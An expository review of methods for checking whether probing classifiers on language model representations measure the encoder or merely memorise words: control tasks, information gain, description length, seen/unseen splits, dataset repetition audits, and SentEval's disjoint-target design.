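Mutual information does nothing by itself to exclude memorising, because a word's identity is informative about its tag. Pimentel and colleagues deal with this through a control function, c, which discards the context and keeps only the word type. They then measure how much more the full vector supplies, a quantity they call the gain:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

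In one version, the control gave the probe only a code for the word's identity, which made the probe a lookup table. For English, the word alone reduced uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.64, or by 82%, and BERT's gain over this control was 0.41 bits. In the other version, the control was a fastText vector, which is pretrained and the same for a word in every context. BERT's gain over fastText in English was only 0.16 bits.

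In tagging, BERT's estimated gain over fastText was positive in five of eleven languages and never above 9% of the entropy. The other estimates were zero or negative, although in theory the gain can't be negative, because discarding context can't add information. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training good probes on limited data. In labelling the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's gain was positive in every language and highest in English, at about 12%. The researchers conclude that tagging is a poor test of contextual vectors because most words have a predictable tag.

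The gain has an advantage over selectivity for detecting shortcuts because it uses the real labels to measure how much the vector adds to what the word already reveals about the property. Selectivity depends on how well a probe stores labels that have nothing to do with the words.

The argument for using the strongest probe has a problem when taken to its limit. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT gives every word in every sentence a different vector, and Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a similar property for current transformer language models. Under this assumption, one could in principle reconstruct a sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore show how far English sentences determine their tags, but nothing about BERT.

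Pimentel and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves. They recommend studying how easy a property is to extract, but leave others to define "easy". This concession restores much of the case for limiting probes, since a small probe is a crude test of whether a property is easy to extract.

### Control accuracy also depends on the encoder

Hewitt and Liang describe the control task as one that only the probe can learn. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that learning it also depends on the encoder. They tested a method that has no separate classifier. It places a sequence of trainable vectors before the sentence, repeats the word to be tagged after it, and has the language model GPT-2, with its weights frozen, predict the tag as the next token. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, on both the trained model and a copy with randomly reset weights.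 Accuracies are in per cent.

| Method | Trained: real | Trained: control | Selectivity | Reset: real | Reset: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The two standard checks lead to opposite conclusions about prompting. It has the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained model, which suggests that it memorises the most. But on the reset model it barely beats always guessing the most common tag, at 12.58%, so it seems to learn almost nothing by itself.

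The control scores explain the conflict. If they depended only on the probe, they would be the same on both models, but they were lower on the reset model by 13 points for logistic regression, 24 for the larger probe and 67 for prompting. A probe can recall a word's label only if it can recognise the word, which was much harder in the reset model. Hewitt and Liang's results for the two ELMo layers fit this explanation.

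Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same set of vectors. Between layers or models, a difference in selectivity may come partly from how easily a probe can identify words from their vectors. The two studies also used "untrained" differently. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the network above them, which left words easy to identify, while Li and colleagues reset the whole model, including the word vectors.

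### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily labels can be extracted from vectors. Their measure, description length, is the number of bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels when both have the vectors but only she has the labels. If the vectors have a simple relation to the labels, she can use it to shorten the message. Bob doesn't have her trained probe, so the message must also convey it, directly or indirectly, and the description length includes those bits.

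One method, the online code, avoids sending the probe. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any compression. She and Bob each train the same probe on those labels, and she uses its predictions to compress the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, with the data roughly doubling each time, until all the labels have gone across. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first portion,

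description length = t₁ · log₂K − Σ log₂ p(next portion | probe trained on all earlier portions)

If the probe can learn a rule from a few hundred words, nearly all the later portions take few bits to encode. A probe that memorises needs extra bits whenever a new word appears, because nothing it has stored predicts that word's label. The other method, the variational code, explicitly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. Weights that need little precision take fewer bits, and training removes units that add more bits than they save.

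Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task, using a probe with two hidden layers known to have low selectivity. On ELMo's first contextual layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the control labels, a seemingly modest difference. The variational code took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the control labels, over five times as many. The online code took 96 and 515 kilobits, respectively. Sending the labels uncompressed would have taken about 5,100 kilobits.

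On ELMo's input layer, where the vectors contain no context, the probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on the real one (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. This is because a word without context always determines its control label but only usually determines its real tag. The real tags still had the shorter code, at 163 kilobits against 267 for the control labels, because they follow a pattern across words, whereas the control labels have to be learned one word at a time.

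Voita and Titov report that description length stayed stable across ten probe settings in which accuracy-based conclusions changed, so researchers don't have to search for a selective probe. This answers the complaint that the choice of restrictions is arbitrary. But description length is a poor guard against surface cues. It penalises long lists of exceptions, whereas a cue such as sentence length is simple and quick to learn, so description length will be low if such a cue predicts the labels.

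### Controls in recent work

All these tools remain in use. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting control-task baselines and using the least expressive probe that works. They suggest using description length to weigh accuracy against complexity, and urge caution when only a non-linear probe succeeds. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) includes a description-length probe and explains the online code much as Voita and Titov do.

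Control tasks are hardest to apply when the label doesn't belong to a single word. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built one for part-of-speech tagging in six languages, including Swahili, Igbo and isiXhosa. In most models, selectivity was low in the early layers and rose in the middle and later layers. They could not build a control for classifying news articles by topic, because no individual word has the label, and they saw no obvious way to build one for names that span several words. They used untrained encoders as the baseline for both tasks. A control would be easier to build for a tense task, even though the label belongs to a whole sentence, because a researcher could assign a random label to each main verb.

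A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a model's internal vector as a combination of a few active features from a very large set, in the hope that individual features will be interpretable. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict parts of speech from such features in Llama 3 8B. To control for word identity, they retrained the probes after giving every word type a random tag. Accuracy was 0.88 with the real tags and 0.54 with the random ones. They conclude that lexical identity plays a minor role.

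The control makes it unlikely that the probe reached 0.88 with an arbitrary list of words. The broader conclusion is doubtful because, in the same study, a baseline probe on Llama's input embeddings, which contain no context, also scored 0.88. A probe can therefore match the result using only information about the word type. It may rely on something that noun embeddings have in common, which a random-label control can't detect because random labels destroy that kind of pattern. Bondielli and colleagues note that a few features for specific word forms would be enough to cover a small class such as determiners.

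### Do disjoint words make control tasks unnecessary?

Datta and colleagues decided against a control task in their study of letter counting. Their linear probes, one for each letter, were more than 80% accurate at most layers. They argue that memorising can't explain this accuracy because they split the data by word type, a token's identity doesn't reveal its spelling, and a linear probe has little capacity to memorise.

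They are right about the recall of whole words, and this follows from Hewitt and Liang's own formula. If none of the word types in the test set appeared in training, a probe can do no better than chance on a control task, so running the control would add nothing.

The appeal to a simple probe is less convincing, because a linear probe scored 71.2% on Hewitt and Liang's control task. The split also does not rule out recall of units smaller than a word. Language models break many words into several tokens, and for whole words the probe read the vector at the last token. If a model splits "happiness" and "sadness" so that both end in the token "ness", the two words can fall on opposite sides of the split while sharing that token. A probe for the letter "s" could then learn that "ness" means the word has at least two. Datta and colleagues reply that the full combination of tokens is always new,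 but part of a combination can still improve a guess. Their separate test on individual tokens avoids this problem, because no token appeared in both the training and test data. Accuracy in that test exceeded 90% in the early layers.

Related words raise a similar problem. "Apple" and "apples" are different word types with the same number of "p"s, and their vectors are likely to be close together. A split by word type can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. A split by word family would keep both in the same set.

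No disjoint split removes word length as a cue. Datta and colleagues balanced their classes by letter count but did not match the words for length, and longer words tend to contain more of any letter. To estimate the size of this effect with a simple model, suppose that each position in a word of length L holds the target letter with the same small probability, independently of the others. The odds that the word contains the letter three times rather than once are then proportional to (L − 1)(L − 2). This product is 12 for five letters and 182 for fifteen, so the odds are about 15 times higher for the longer word. Balancing the classes multiplies both odds by the same factor, so their ratio does not change.

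A probe that uses only length would therefore beat chance on words outside its training data. Length is unlikely to explain accuracies above 80%, since words of equal length often differ in their counts, but it could explain part of the margin over chance. To measure how much, one could train the same classifier on only the word's length and its last token, or choose test words so that every count has the same distribution of lengths.

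## How much memorisation standard data allow: seen words, unseen words and repeated items

Comparing a probe's accuracy on words seen in training with its accuracy on unseen words can show how much the probe relied on memory when it learned the real labels, which a control task can't show. A probe that has learned a rule should do equally well on both groups of words. In *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, Rosa, Musil and Mareček worked out how to make this comparison fair.

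### Making seen and unseen words comparable

In an ordinary test set, the words that never occurred in training are mostly rare, and probes tend to do worse on rare words. Li and Subramani found that accuracy rises strongly with a word's frequency and that rarer words account for most of the errors. A gap in accuracy between seen and unseen words would therefore reflect rarity as well as memorisation.

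Rosa and colleagues remove this difference by randomly dividing the training sentences into two halves. They train the probe on one half and then apply it to the usual test set. A test word counts as seen if it occurs only in the half used for training, and as unseen if it occurs only in the other half. They ignore words that occur in both halves or in neither. For example, if both training sentences with "ladder" land in the half used for training and both with "anvil" land in the other, "ladder" is seen and "anvil" is unseen, but the reverse was equally likely. The two groups differ only by chance, so higher accuracy on seen words is a sign of memorising. Rosa and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times with new divisions and pooled the results.

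They tried the method on a network that translates Czech into English, probing for part of speech with a hand-annotated Czech corpus. They compared the static vectors that the network looks up for each word with the contextual vectors that its encoder produces. They also compared a linear probe with one that has a hidden layer of 512 units. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the smallest and largest training sets. Because of rounding, some gaps differ by 0.1 from the difference between the scores shown.

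| Vectors and probe | 50 sentences: seen | Unseen | Gap | 30,000 sentences: seen | Unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, linear | 98.5 | 74.3 | 24.1 | 93.5 | 88.0 | 5.4 |
| Static, hidden layer | 98.5 | 76.6 | 21.8 | 98.4 | 94.2 | 4.1 |
| Contextual, linear | 90.5 | 87.3 | 3.3 | 95.8 | 95.9 | 0.0 |
| Contextual, hidden layer | 97.7 | 93.3 | 4.4 | 97.7 | 96.1 | 1.6 |

Memorising is a much bigger problem with static vectors, as expected, since a word has the same vector every time it occurs. For the linear probe on static vectors, the gap between seen and unseen words shrinks as the training set grows, with accuracy rising by almost 14 points on unseen words and falling by 5 on seen words. This is probably because a linear probe has a fixed number of weights, so it can't store an ever longer list of words and has to rely more on what they have in common. The probe with a hidden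 layer still gets 98.4% of the seen words right after 30,000 sentences.

With contextual vectors and the largest training set, the linear probe shows no gap between seen and unseen words. The probe with a hidden layer scores 1.9 points higher than the linear one on seen words but only 0.2 points higher on unseen words. A researcher who looked only at seen words might conclude that the larger probe extracts more grammatical information, when most of its advantage comes from memorising words.

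Rosa and colleagues conclude that the stronger probe memorises more. Their figures support this for contextual vectors, but for static vectors the linear probe has the larger gap between performance on seen and unseen words at all seven training sizes. The stronger probe stores at least as many labels there, but it also generalises better to unseen words, which narrows the gap. The size of the gap therefore doesn't show how many labels a probe has stored.

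The gaps are much smaller than Hewitt and Liang's control-task scores might suggest. In their experiment, a probe with one hidden layer could learn random labels with 92.8% accuracy, but a similar probe on the Czech encoder gained only 1.6 points from having seen a word in training. The comparison is loose because the encoders and languages differ, but it fits the view that a probe that can memorise won't necessarily do so when the vectors give it an easier way to predict the labels.

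### The blind spot for frequent words

The method can only compare words that happen to fall entirely in one half of the training data. If a word occurs in k training sentences, the chance that all of them land in the same half is about

P(word is usable) = 2 × (1/2)^k = (1/2)^(k − 1)

A word that occurs in only one sentence is always usable. The chance that a word is usable falls to 1 in 16 if it occurs in five sentences, 1 in 512 if it occurs in ten, and about 1 in 500,000 if it occurs in twenty. Words like "was" and "said" never enter the comparison, although they make up a large share of an ordinary test set.

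A gap of zero therefore means that the probe gains nothing from having seen a rare word in training. It might still have memorised the common words, probably more easily, because it saw hundreds of examples of each instead of one or two. The comparison also excludes more words as the dataset grows. A word that occurs once in every 1,000 sentences is usually usable if it appears in a set of 100 sentences, but in a set of 30,000 it occurs dozens of times and is almost never usable. So the fall from 24.1 points to 5.4 reflects a change in the words tested as well as the benefit of more training.

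Rosa and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the method for very frequent words. They argue that a translation network probably treats such words as special cases, so there is little abstraction for a probe to find, and that abstraction should show most clearly in rarer words. They accept that the weak coverage of medium-frequency words, such as common nouns and verbs, is a shortcoming. It is a serious one for a tense task, because common verbs are the target words in many of the sentences.

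One way to study a common word is to compare it with itself. "Walk" can be a noun or a verb, and since the word is the same in both cases, its identity alone can't reveal which it is. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, averaged a model's vectors for each word in each class and divided the average into parts:

M(word, class) = μ + α(word) + β(class) + γ(word, class)

Here μ is the overall average, α is what both uses of "walk" have in common, β is what "walk" as a verb shares with other verbs, and γ is specific to "walk" as a verb. They found γ in all six language models they tested. It grew across the layers and contained information about the class beyond what β supplies.

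This matters for probing because a probe could use either β or γ to recognise the verb. A probe that uses β should also recognise verbs that were not in its training data, while one that uses γ needs training examples of that particular word and in effect memorises separate entries for the noun and the verb. Testing on ambiguous words therefore rules out memorising one label per word, but not memorising a separate entry for each of a word's uses.

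### Splitting the vocabulary instead of the sentences

The vocabulary split that Bisazza and Tump had used two years earlier does put frequent words in the test data. They ran complete sentences through the encoder, but used only the vectors of words in one half of the vocabulary for training and only those of words in the other half for testing. A common word is as likely to be in the test half as a rare one.

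Including common words matters because they are probably the ones a limited probe memorises. A linear classifier can fit arbitrary two-way labels for only about twice as many points as it has inputs, so with vectors of 1,000 numbers it can fit roughly 2,000 of the 30,000 words. The linear probe could still reach 86% on the random labels because a few thousand common words make up most of a text.

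Bisazza and Tump also removed every word that was ambiguous for the feature under test, such as a verb form shared by two tenses. This made the labels cleaner, but a classifier that memorised a word's label would then always be right about that word. Without the vocabulary split, memorising would therefore have been especially effective.

With the split, probes on static vectors did no better than guessing for number and gender, as for tense. Bisazza and Tump repeated the test for words of different frequencies and got the same result even for frequent words. In the Czech network, however, probes on static vectors identified the part of speech of unseen words with 88 to 94% accuracy. Static vectors from a translation encoder may therefore carry part of speech, but not inflection, in a form that generalises across words, although the two studies used different networks and languages.

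The contextual vectors did carry all three features. Probes found French gender most accurately when the encoder was trained to translate into Italian, where a noun often keeps its gender, and least accurately when it was trained to translate into English, which hardly marks gender. When Bisazza and Tump retrained the French-to-Italian system on Italian with all gender marking removed, gender accuracy fell sharply, even though translation quality rose slightly. Without the split, memorisation could have hidden these differences, because a probe that had memorised the genders of French nouns would have done well with every encoder that kept the nouns recognisable.

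Rosa and colleagues like the approach but point out a possible leak. The test words still occur in the training sentences, and a contextual vector contains information about neighbouring words. Suppose that in "Les arbres sont hauts" ("the trees are tall"), "arbres" is a training word and "hauts" a test word. The vector of "arbres" may contain traces of "hauts", and because French adjectives agree with their nouns, the label "plural" is correct for both. The probe could then learn to connect traces of "hauts" with "plural" before the test. Nobody has measured how much this helps the probe. The leak can't affect the static vectors, and it can't occur under Rosa and colleagues' own method, because their training sentences contain no unseen words.

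### Why untrained encoders did so well

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that probes did surprisingly well on an untrained encoder, which has learned nothing about grammar. They probed recurrent networks for part of speech and for supertags, 1,327 detailed labels that describe how a word combines with the words around it. Their training set was the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper sentences. The untrained network reached 93.8% on part of speech and 85.4% on supertags, compared with 97.0% and 93.1% for the best trained network.

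Zhang and Bowman suspected memorisation, and their word-level baseline shows how high it can score. A lookup table scored 89.9% on part of speech. A probe on untrained static vectors scored 90.2%. These vectors are a fixed set of random numbers for each word, so the probe was in effect a lookup table too. The untrained network's contextual vectors also contain information about the neighbouring words. Zhang and Bowman proposed that the probe used this information to memorise whole configurations of words with their labels, which would explain its higher score on these vectors.

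Memorisation can only help a probe if the test data repeat items from its training data. Zhang and Bowman therefore reduced the probe's training data to 1% of the sentences. On part-of-speech tagging, the untrained network dropped to 74.5%, below the 81.8% that the lookup table scored with the same data, while the best trained network still reached 94.8%. The gap between the best trained network and the untrained one grew from 3 points to 20 on this task, and from 8 points to 22 on supertags.

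Zhang and Bowman also trained probes to identify nearby words from a vector, and the untrained networks beat every trained one. The trained networks' advantage in tagging therefore can't come from keeping words easier to recognise. Zhang and Bowman take this as confirmation that probes on trained networks aren't simply memorising. The result supports the view that memorising doesn't explain the advantage over untrained networks, but a probe on a trained network may still get part of its score that way.

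Small gaps also appeared in later work on other tasks. Voita and Titov compared the trained language model ELMo with a version whose upper layers had random weights. On seven tasks, the trained model's first contextual layer scored between 1.5 points (named entities, 95.0% against 93.5%) and 8.8 points (phrase types) higher. Such results led many researchers to suspect that the probe learns the task by itself and that its accuracy is weak evidence about the encoder. Voita and Titov responded by replacing accuracy with description length.

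### An audit of 17 data sets

In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) looked for the problem in the data instead, auditing 17 edge probing data sets. In edge probing tasks, the probe receives the vector of one word or phrase, or the averaged vectors of two, and predicts a label. For example, it may have to label "Napoleon Bonaparte" as a person, or "the waiter" as the one who does the spilling in "the waiter spilled the soup".

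For part of speech, a probe could label 97.1% of test items in the Penn Treebank and 98.1% in OntoNotes, a larger corpus, by recalling an identical item from training. The share was 86.9% for one set of named entities, 32.1% for semantic roles (who did what to whom) and 3.4% for SemEval, where the task is to name the relation between two nouns.

The highest figures probably overstate what recall can achieve. The audit defines them as the share of test items that occur in training with only one label. Guessing from the distribution of an item's training labels should then solve at least as many items, but the audit reports a lower figure for that method in every data set (42.0% for Penn Treebank part of speech). Perhaps the 97.1% includes every item that occurs in training with the right label at least once, even if it also occurs with others. A lookup table can't get all of those right, and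 Zhang and Bowman's scored 89.9% on the same treebank. Either way, nearly all the test items also occur in training, so even a probe that failed on every new item would lose only about 3 points of overall accuracy.

Repeated items make memorising possible, but a probe may not rely on them. Ray Choudhury and Kalra therefore removed the repeated items from the test sets and measured how far each probe's accuracy fell. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and versions of both with all weights random. The table shows the results for BERT and a probe with one hidden layer. The audit reports the scores after filtering and the relative drops. Dividing each filtered score by one minus the drop gives the score before filtering.

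| Data set | Repeated items (%) | Trained: before | Trained: after | Untrained: before | Untrained: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97.1 | 97.1 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 48.8 |
| Phrase chunks (CoNLL) | 89.9 | 94.7 | 84.9 | 74.2 | 50.2 |
| Named entities (CoNLL) | 86.9 | 96.9 | 86.6 | 85.0 | 57.3 |
| Whether two words are linked (Penn Treebank) | 68.0 | 90.1 | 86.7 | 82.2 | 80.1 |
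| How two words are linked (Penn Treebank) | 62.2 | 93.1 | 86.9 | 65.2 | 44.1 |
| Semantic roles (OntoNotes) | 32.1 | 84.6 | 80.3 | 59.8 | 51.1 |
| Relations between nouns (SemEval) | 3.4 | 65.5 | 65.0 | 26.1 | 26.0 |

Removing the repeats lowered accuracy more for the untrained encoders than for the trained ones in 11 of the 17 data sets. In the Penn Treebank part-of-speech task, the trained model's lead grew from 14 points to 36. The 11 include coreference only after a correction. In that task, the probe decides whether two phrases refer to the same thing, and removing the repeats mostly raised a linear probe's accuracy because 78% of the test items had the answer "no". Once Ray Choudhury and Kalra balanced the answers, accuracy fell as expected, and it fell further for the untrained encoders.

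In four of the other six data sets, few items were repeats, so filtering changed little. The remaining two test whether one word in a sentence depends grammatically on another. In the Penn Treebank version, 68% of the items were repeats, but removing them lowered both encoders' scores by only a few points, so a high share of repeats isn't enough to show that a probe relied on them. Ray Choudhury and Kalra call it surprising that the effect of filtering depends on the task, and they rule out data set size and the number of labels as explanations.

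### How far the data explain the doubts

If nearly every test item also appears in the training data, a probe can score well on any encoder that keeps the items recognisable, even one with random weights. Trained and untrained encoders then get similar scores, which makes the probe look useless. When the repeated items are removed, the same simple probes clearly separate the two encoders. This suggests that some of the doubts about probes arose from the data researchers used to test them.

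It is less certain how many of the doubts this resolves, because the audit's gaps between trained and random versions of a model were already large before filtering. On OntoNotes part of speech, Voita and Titov found a gap of 2.1 points for ELMo, while the audit's scores imply a gap of about 17 points for BERT with all the repeats still in place. On SemEval, Voita and Titov's gap was 6 points and the audit's was 39. Repeated items can't explain that difference, because SemEval has hardly any.

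As in the studies of control tasks, some encoders were only partly random. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while the audit randomised everything. Architecture also seems to matter. Zhang and Bowman's fully random recurrent network came within about 3 points of the best trained network on part of speech, while the fully random BERT was 14 points behind on the same treebank. A word may be harder to recognise after passing through many random transformer layers, as in the reset GPT-2 that Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested. Ray Choudhury and Kalra didn't repeat their filtering on ELMo or another recurrent network, where the small gaps had first caused concern.

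Filtering can also leave an unrepresentative test set, a weakness that the symmetric method was designed to avoid. When 97% of the items are repeats, the other 3%, about 1,600 words in the Penn Treebank test set, are mostly rare words and unusual uses. The trained encoder's loss of 13 points may come from their difficulty instead of from memorising. Comparing two encoders on the same items helps but doesn't fully solve this, because only the trained encoder had seen many of these rare words during its own training. The untrained encoder's larger loss is good evidence that it depended on repetition, but we can't tell from it how much of the trained encoder's original score came from memory.

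For tasks with two words or phrases, the filter is also weaker than a lexical split because it removes a test item only if the same pair occurred in training. A SemEval pair such as "shaman" and "herbs" remains in the test set even if "herbs" occurred in several training pairs with the same relation. The experiments on hypernyms showed that a classifier can do well by memorising just one word of a pair, so the 3.4% for SemEval is a lower limit on what memorising could explain.

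Ray Choudhury and Kalra go further and question whether description length is needed on large data sets. They point to a standard approximation for the part of the message that describes the probe:

cost of the probe ≈ (p/2) · log n

where p is the number of weights and n the number of examples. Neither depends on the encoder, so with the same probe and data, this cost would be the same for a trained and an untrained encoder, and comparing description lengths would add little to comparing how well the probes fit. But Voita and Titov's measurements don't behave this way. With the same probe and the same number of examples, the part of the code that describes the probe was several times larger for random labels than for real parts of speech. The approximation assumes a well-behaved family of models and very large n, whereas their codes also reflect how many weights a probe really uses or how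 quickly it learns from a few examples. Ray Choudhury and Kalra themselves say that their argument isn't a general criticism of such methods.

### Repeated items in recent studies

Some recent studies group related examples before they split the data, so there are no repeats to filter out afterwards. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) probed language models at many stages of training, for instance to find when a model begins to represent whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. For almost all their probes, they put prompts that shared a noun, a pair of names or a pair of numbers in the same part of the data, so that none of these appeared in both the training and test data. They also ran probes on the untrained model, to see what can be decoded before the model learns anything; on the prompt's words alone, to see whether surface features are enough;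 and on random numbers.

Sometimes a test set should include words seen in training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) includes probes for statistics of two-word and three-word sequences. It splits the data so that no test sequence occurs in training, then keeps only the test sequences whose parts do. This leaves 451 of 1,035 two-word sequences and 3,004 of 7,518 three-word sequences. A probe therefore can't recall the answer for a whole sequence or fail merely because a word is new to it, but it may still use what it has memorised about each part. Where its training and test sets share word types, the paper notes that a control probe can score highly by memorising which word is which.

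## How a guarded suite was built: disjoint targets and matched distractors in SentEval

Most of the data sets in that audit reused annotated corpora for probing, so common words recurred in them as they do in ordinary text. Conneau and colleagues built their ten tasks specifically for probing and could choose which sentences went into each split. They wanted each task to need only a single sentence vector as input, have enough examples to train probes with several layers, and control for nuisance factors such as word cues and sentence length.

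### The raw material

The sentences come from the Toronto Book Corpus, a large collection of books, and are 5 to 28 words long. The Stanford Parser, a program that identifies parts of speech and grammatical structure, supplied the labels wherever a task needed them. Each task has 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

Automatic labeling made this size practical, but in hand checks like the one for subject number, only 84% to 88% of the labels were correct, depending on the task.

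Conneau and colleagues also gave each class an equal number of sentences, so that a probe gains nothing by favouring a common answer. The balance may not be exact in every task, because always guessing the most common class scores 20.0% on the six sentence-length classes and 17.9% on the eight tree-depth classes, where equal classes would give 16.7% and 12.5%.

| Task | What the probe must predict | Classes | Guard |
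|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Number of words, in six ranges | 6 | None |
| Word content | Which of 1,000 mid-frequency words the sentence contains | 1,000 | Exactly one of the words per sentence |
| Word swap | Whether two adjacent words have changed places | 2 | None |
| Tree depth | Number of levels in the parse tree, from 5 to 12 | 8 | Depth sampled so that it does not track length |
| Top constituents | Sequence of phrases at the top of the parse tree | 20 | None |
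| Tense | Past or present main verb | 2 | No target form shared across sets |
| Subject number | Singular or plural subject | 2 | No target form shared across sets |
| Object number | Singular or plural direct object | 2 | No target form shared across sets |
| Odd word out (SOMO) | Whether a noun or verb has been replaced | 2 | Matched word pairs; no replacement shared across sets; no sentence in both versions |
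| Clause inversion | Whether two joined clauses have changed places | 2 | Balanced clause lengths; no sentence in both versions |

### Target words that never recur

In the tense task, if "walked" is the main verb of a training sentence, it is never the main verb of a validation or test sentence. The same rule applies to the subject noun in the subject-number task and the object noun in the object-number task. A classifier therefore can't label the test sentences by memorising which label went with each target word in training.

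Unlike with word pairs, the rule doesn't require discarding any data here, because each sentence has only one target. The researcher can assign each verb form to one of the three sets, then put every sentence in the same set as its verb.

The rule depends on the parser identifying each sentence's main verb correctly. If it picks the wrong verb, the sentence goes to that verb's side of the split, and the real main verb may then appear as a target on both sides. The rule also applies to words only as targets, so a test verb can still appear in a subordinate clause of a training sentence.

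Conneau and colleagues held out word forms, not lemmas (dictionary entries), so "dog" can be a subject in training and "dogs" a subject in the test. This overlap can't help a probe that memorises number, because a probe that has stored "singular" for anything resembling "dog" will get "dogs" wrong. For tense, the overlap can help or hurt, since a label stored for "walks" is right for "walk" and wrong for "walked". Holding out forms is probably enough for these three tasks, but it would not be enough for a property that all forms of a word share, such as the gender of a German noun.

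### Tree depth without sentence length

Conneau and colleagues used a "structured sampling procedure" to stop a probe for tree depth from relying on sentence length. One of their sentences has 22 tokens but a depth of only 5, because it consists mostly of short phrases strung together.

They don't spell out the procedure, but a later study describes a simple version. Ravishankar, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-Probe*, adapted the suite to five languages. They divided the sentences into ranges by length and took an equal number of trees of each depth from every range. If there are D depths, then

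P(depth | length range) = 1/D

for every range, so knowing the range doesn't improve a guess. Within a range, the longer sentences may still have slightly deeper trees, which is a reason to keep the ranges narrow.

The sampling in the original suite seems to have worked. A classifier given only sentence length scored 18.1% on tree depth, almost the same as always guessing the most common depth.

### Replacement words that fit their neighbours

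The odd-word-out task tests whether a sentence vector encodes that a word doesn't fit its context. Conneau and colleagues replaced a random noun or verb with another noun or verb, and the probe must tell modified sentences from intact ones. A carelessly chosen replacement would often form a rare word pair with its neighbour, which would give away the modified sentence, as in the word-swap task.

They therefore chose replacements that form about equally common pairs with the word before and the word after. The replacement is a matched distractor, and the feature it matches is the corpus frequency of these two pairs, compared on a logarithmic scale. Conneau and colleagues say only that the frequencies are comparable. Ravishankar and colleagues set a limit: the log frequencies may differ by no more than 1. If o is the original word, r the replacement, and a and b the words before and after it,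 the conditions are

|log count(a r) − log count(a o)| ≤ 1

|log count(r b) − log count(o b)| ≤ 1

The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, a difference of 1 means that one pair is about 2.7 times as common as the other. With base 10, it would mean ten times as common, which is a much looser match.

Replacing "letter" in the sentence "He sealed the letter with wax" requires matching the word pairs "the letter" and "letter with". The counts below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

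| Noun | Count after "the" | Log | Difference | Count before "with" | Log | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter (original) | 5,200 | 8.56 | – | 140 | 4.94 | – | – |
| river | 6,900 | 8.84 | 0.28 | 95 | 4.55 | 0.39 | Accepted |
| thunder | 2,100 | 7.65 | 0.91 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.33 | Rejected |

"River" passes both tests, so the altered sentence is "He sealed the river with wax". The new word pairs, "the river" and "river with", are both ordinary English, so the probe can detect the swap only from the fact that people don't seal rivers. "Thunder" passes the first test but fails the second, because "thunder with" is 28 times rarer than "letter with". If the experimenter used "thunder", the probe could detect the swap from the rare word pair without using the sentence's meaning.

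The logarithm matters because it compares ratios. On raw counts, "river" differs from "letter" by 1,700 after "the", while "thunder" differs by only 135 before "with". A limit on raw differences could therefore reject "river", whose mismatch is harmless, and accept "thunder", whose mismatch reveals the answer. The method is least reliable for rare pairs. If the original pair occurs once in the corpus, a candidate pair that occurs twice passes and one that occurs three times fails, although differences between such small counts are largely due to chance.

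Another rule limits memorising by allowing each replacement word in only one of the training, validation and test sets. Without this rule, a probe trained on many sentences where "river" is the intruder might learn to classify any sentence containing "river" as altered.

The second rule is that no sentence appears in both its original and its modified form. Suppose the intact sentence about the letter were in the training set and the version with the river in the test set. A probe that recognised the rest of the sentence would predict "intact" and be wrong, so its score would partly depend on how well it recognises sentences. The rule also has a drawback. Including both versions would guarantee that the unchanged words occur equally often with each label, but with only one version, the experimenter has to rely on chance to even this out over 100,000 sentences.

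Matching the word pairs also makes it more likely that an altered sentence will be acceptable. In one case, the replacement turned a large round cork into a large round onion, which is just as acceptable. Conneau and colleagues asked online workers to judge 1,000 of the test sentences, and the majority judgment matched the label for 81.2% of them. This is only a rough estimate of human accuracy, because each sentence had an average of just 2.5 judgments after the researchers removed unreliable workers.

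The clause inversion task also never includes both versions of a sentence. It takes sentences such as "The shop was closed, but we found another" and swaps the clauses in half of them. If second clauses tend to be longer, a probe could detect the swap from the position of the longer clause. Balancing the sentences by clause length removes that cue.

### What the earlier tasks lacked

The tense and top-constituent tasks come from the 2016 study by Shi and colleagues. Besides their doubt about repeated verbs, Conneau and colleagues say it is unclear whether that study controlled for sentence length. The study also had far fewer training sentences, which they think limited it to simple linear probes.

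More data and stronger probes make the disjoint split more important. A training set of 100,000 sentences contains more verbs, and repeats the common ones more often, than the 9,000 sentences of the earlier study. Zhang and Bowman's results on untrained encoders suggest that enlarging the tense task without a disjoint split would probably have made memorising easier.

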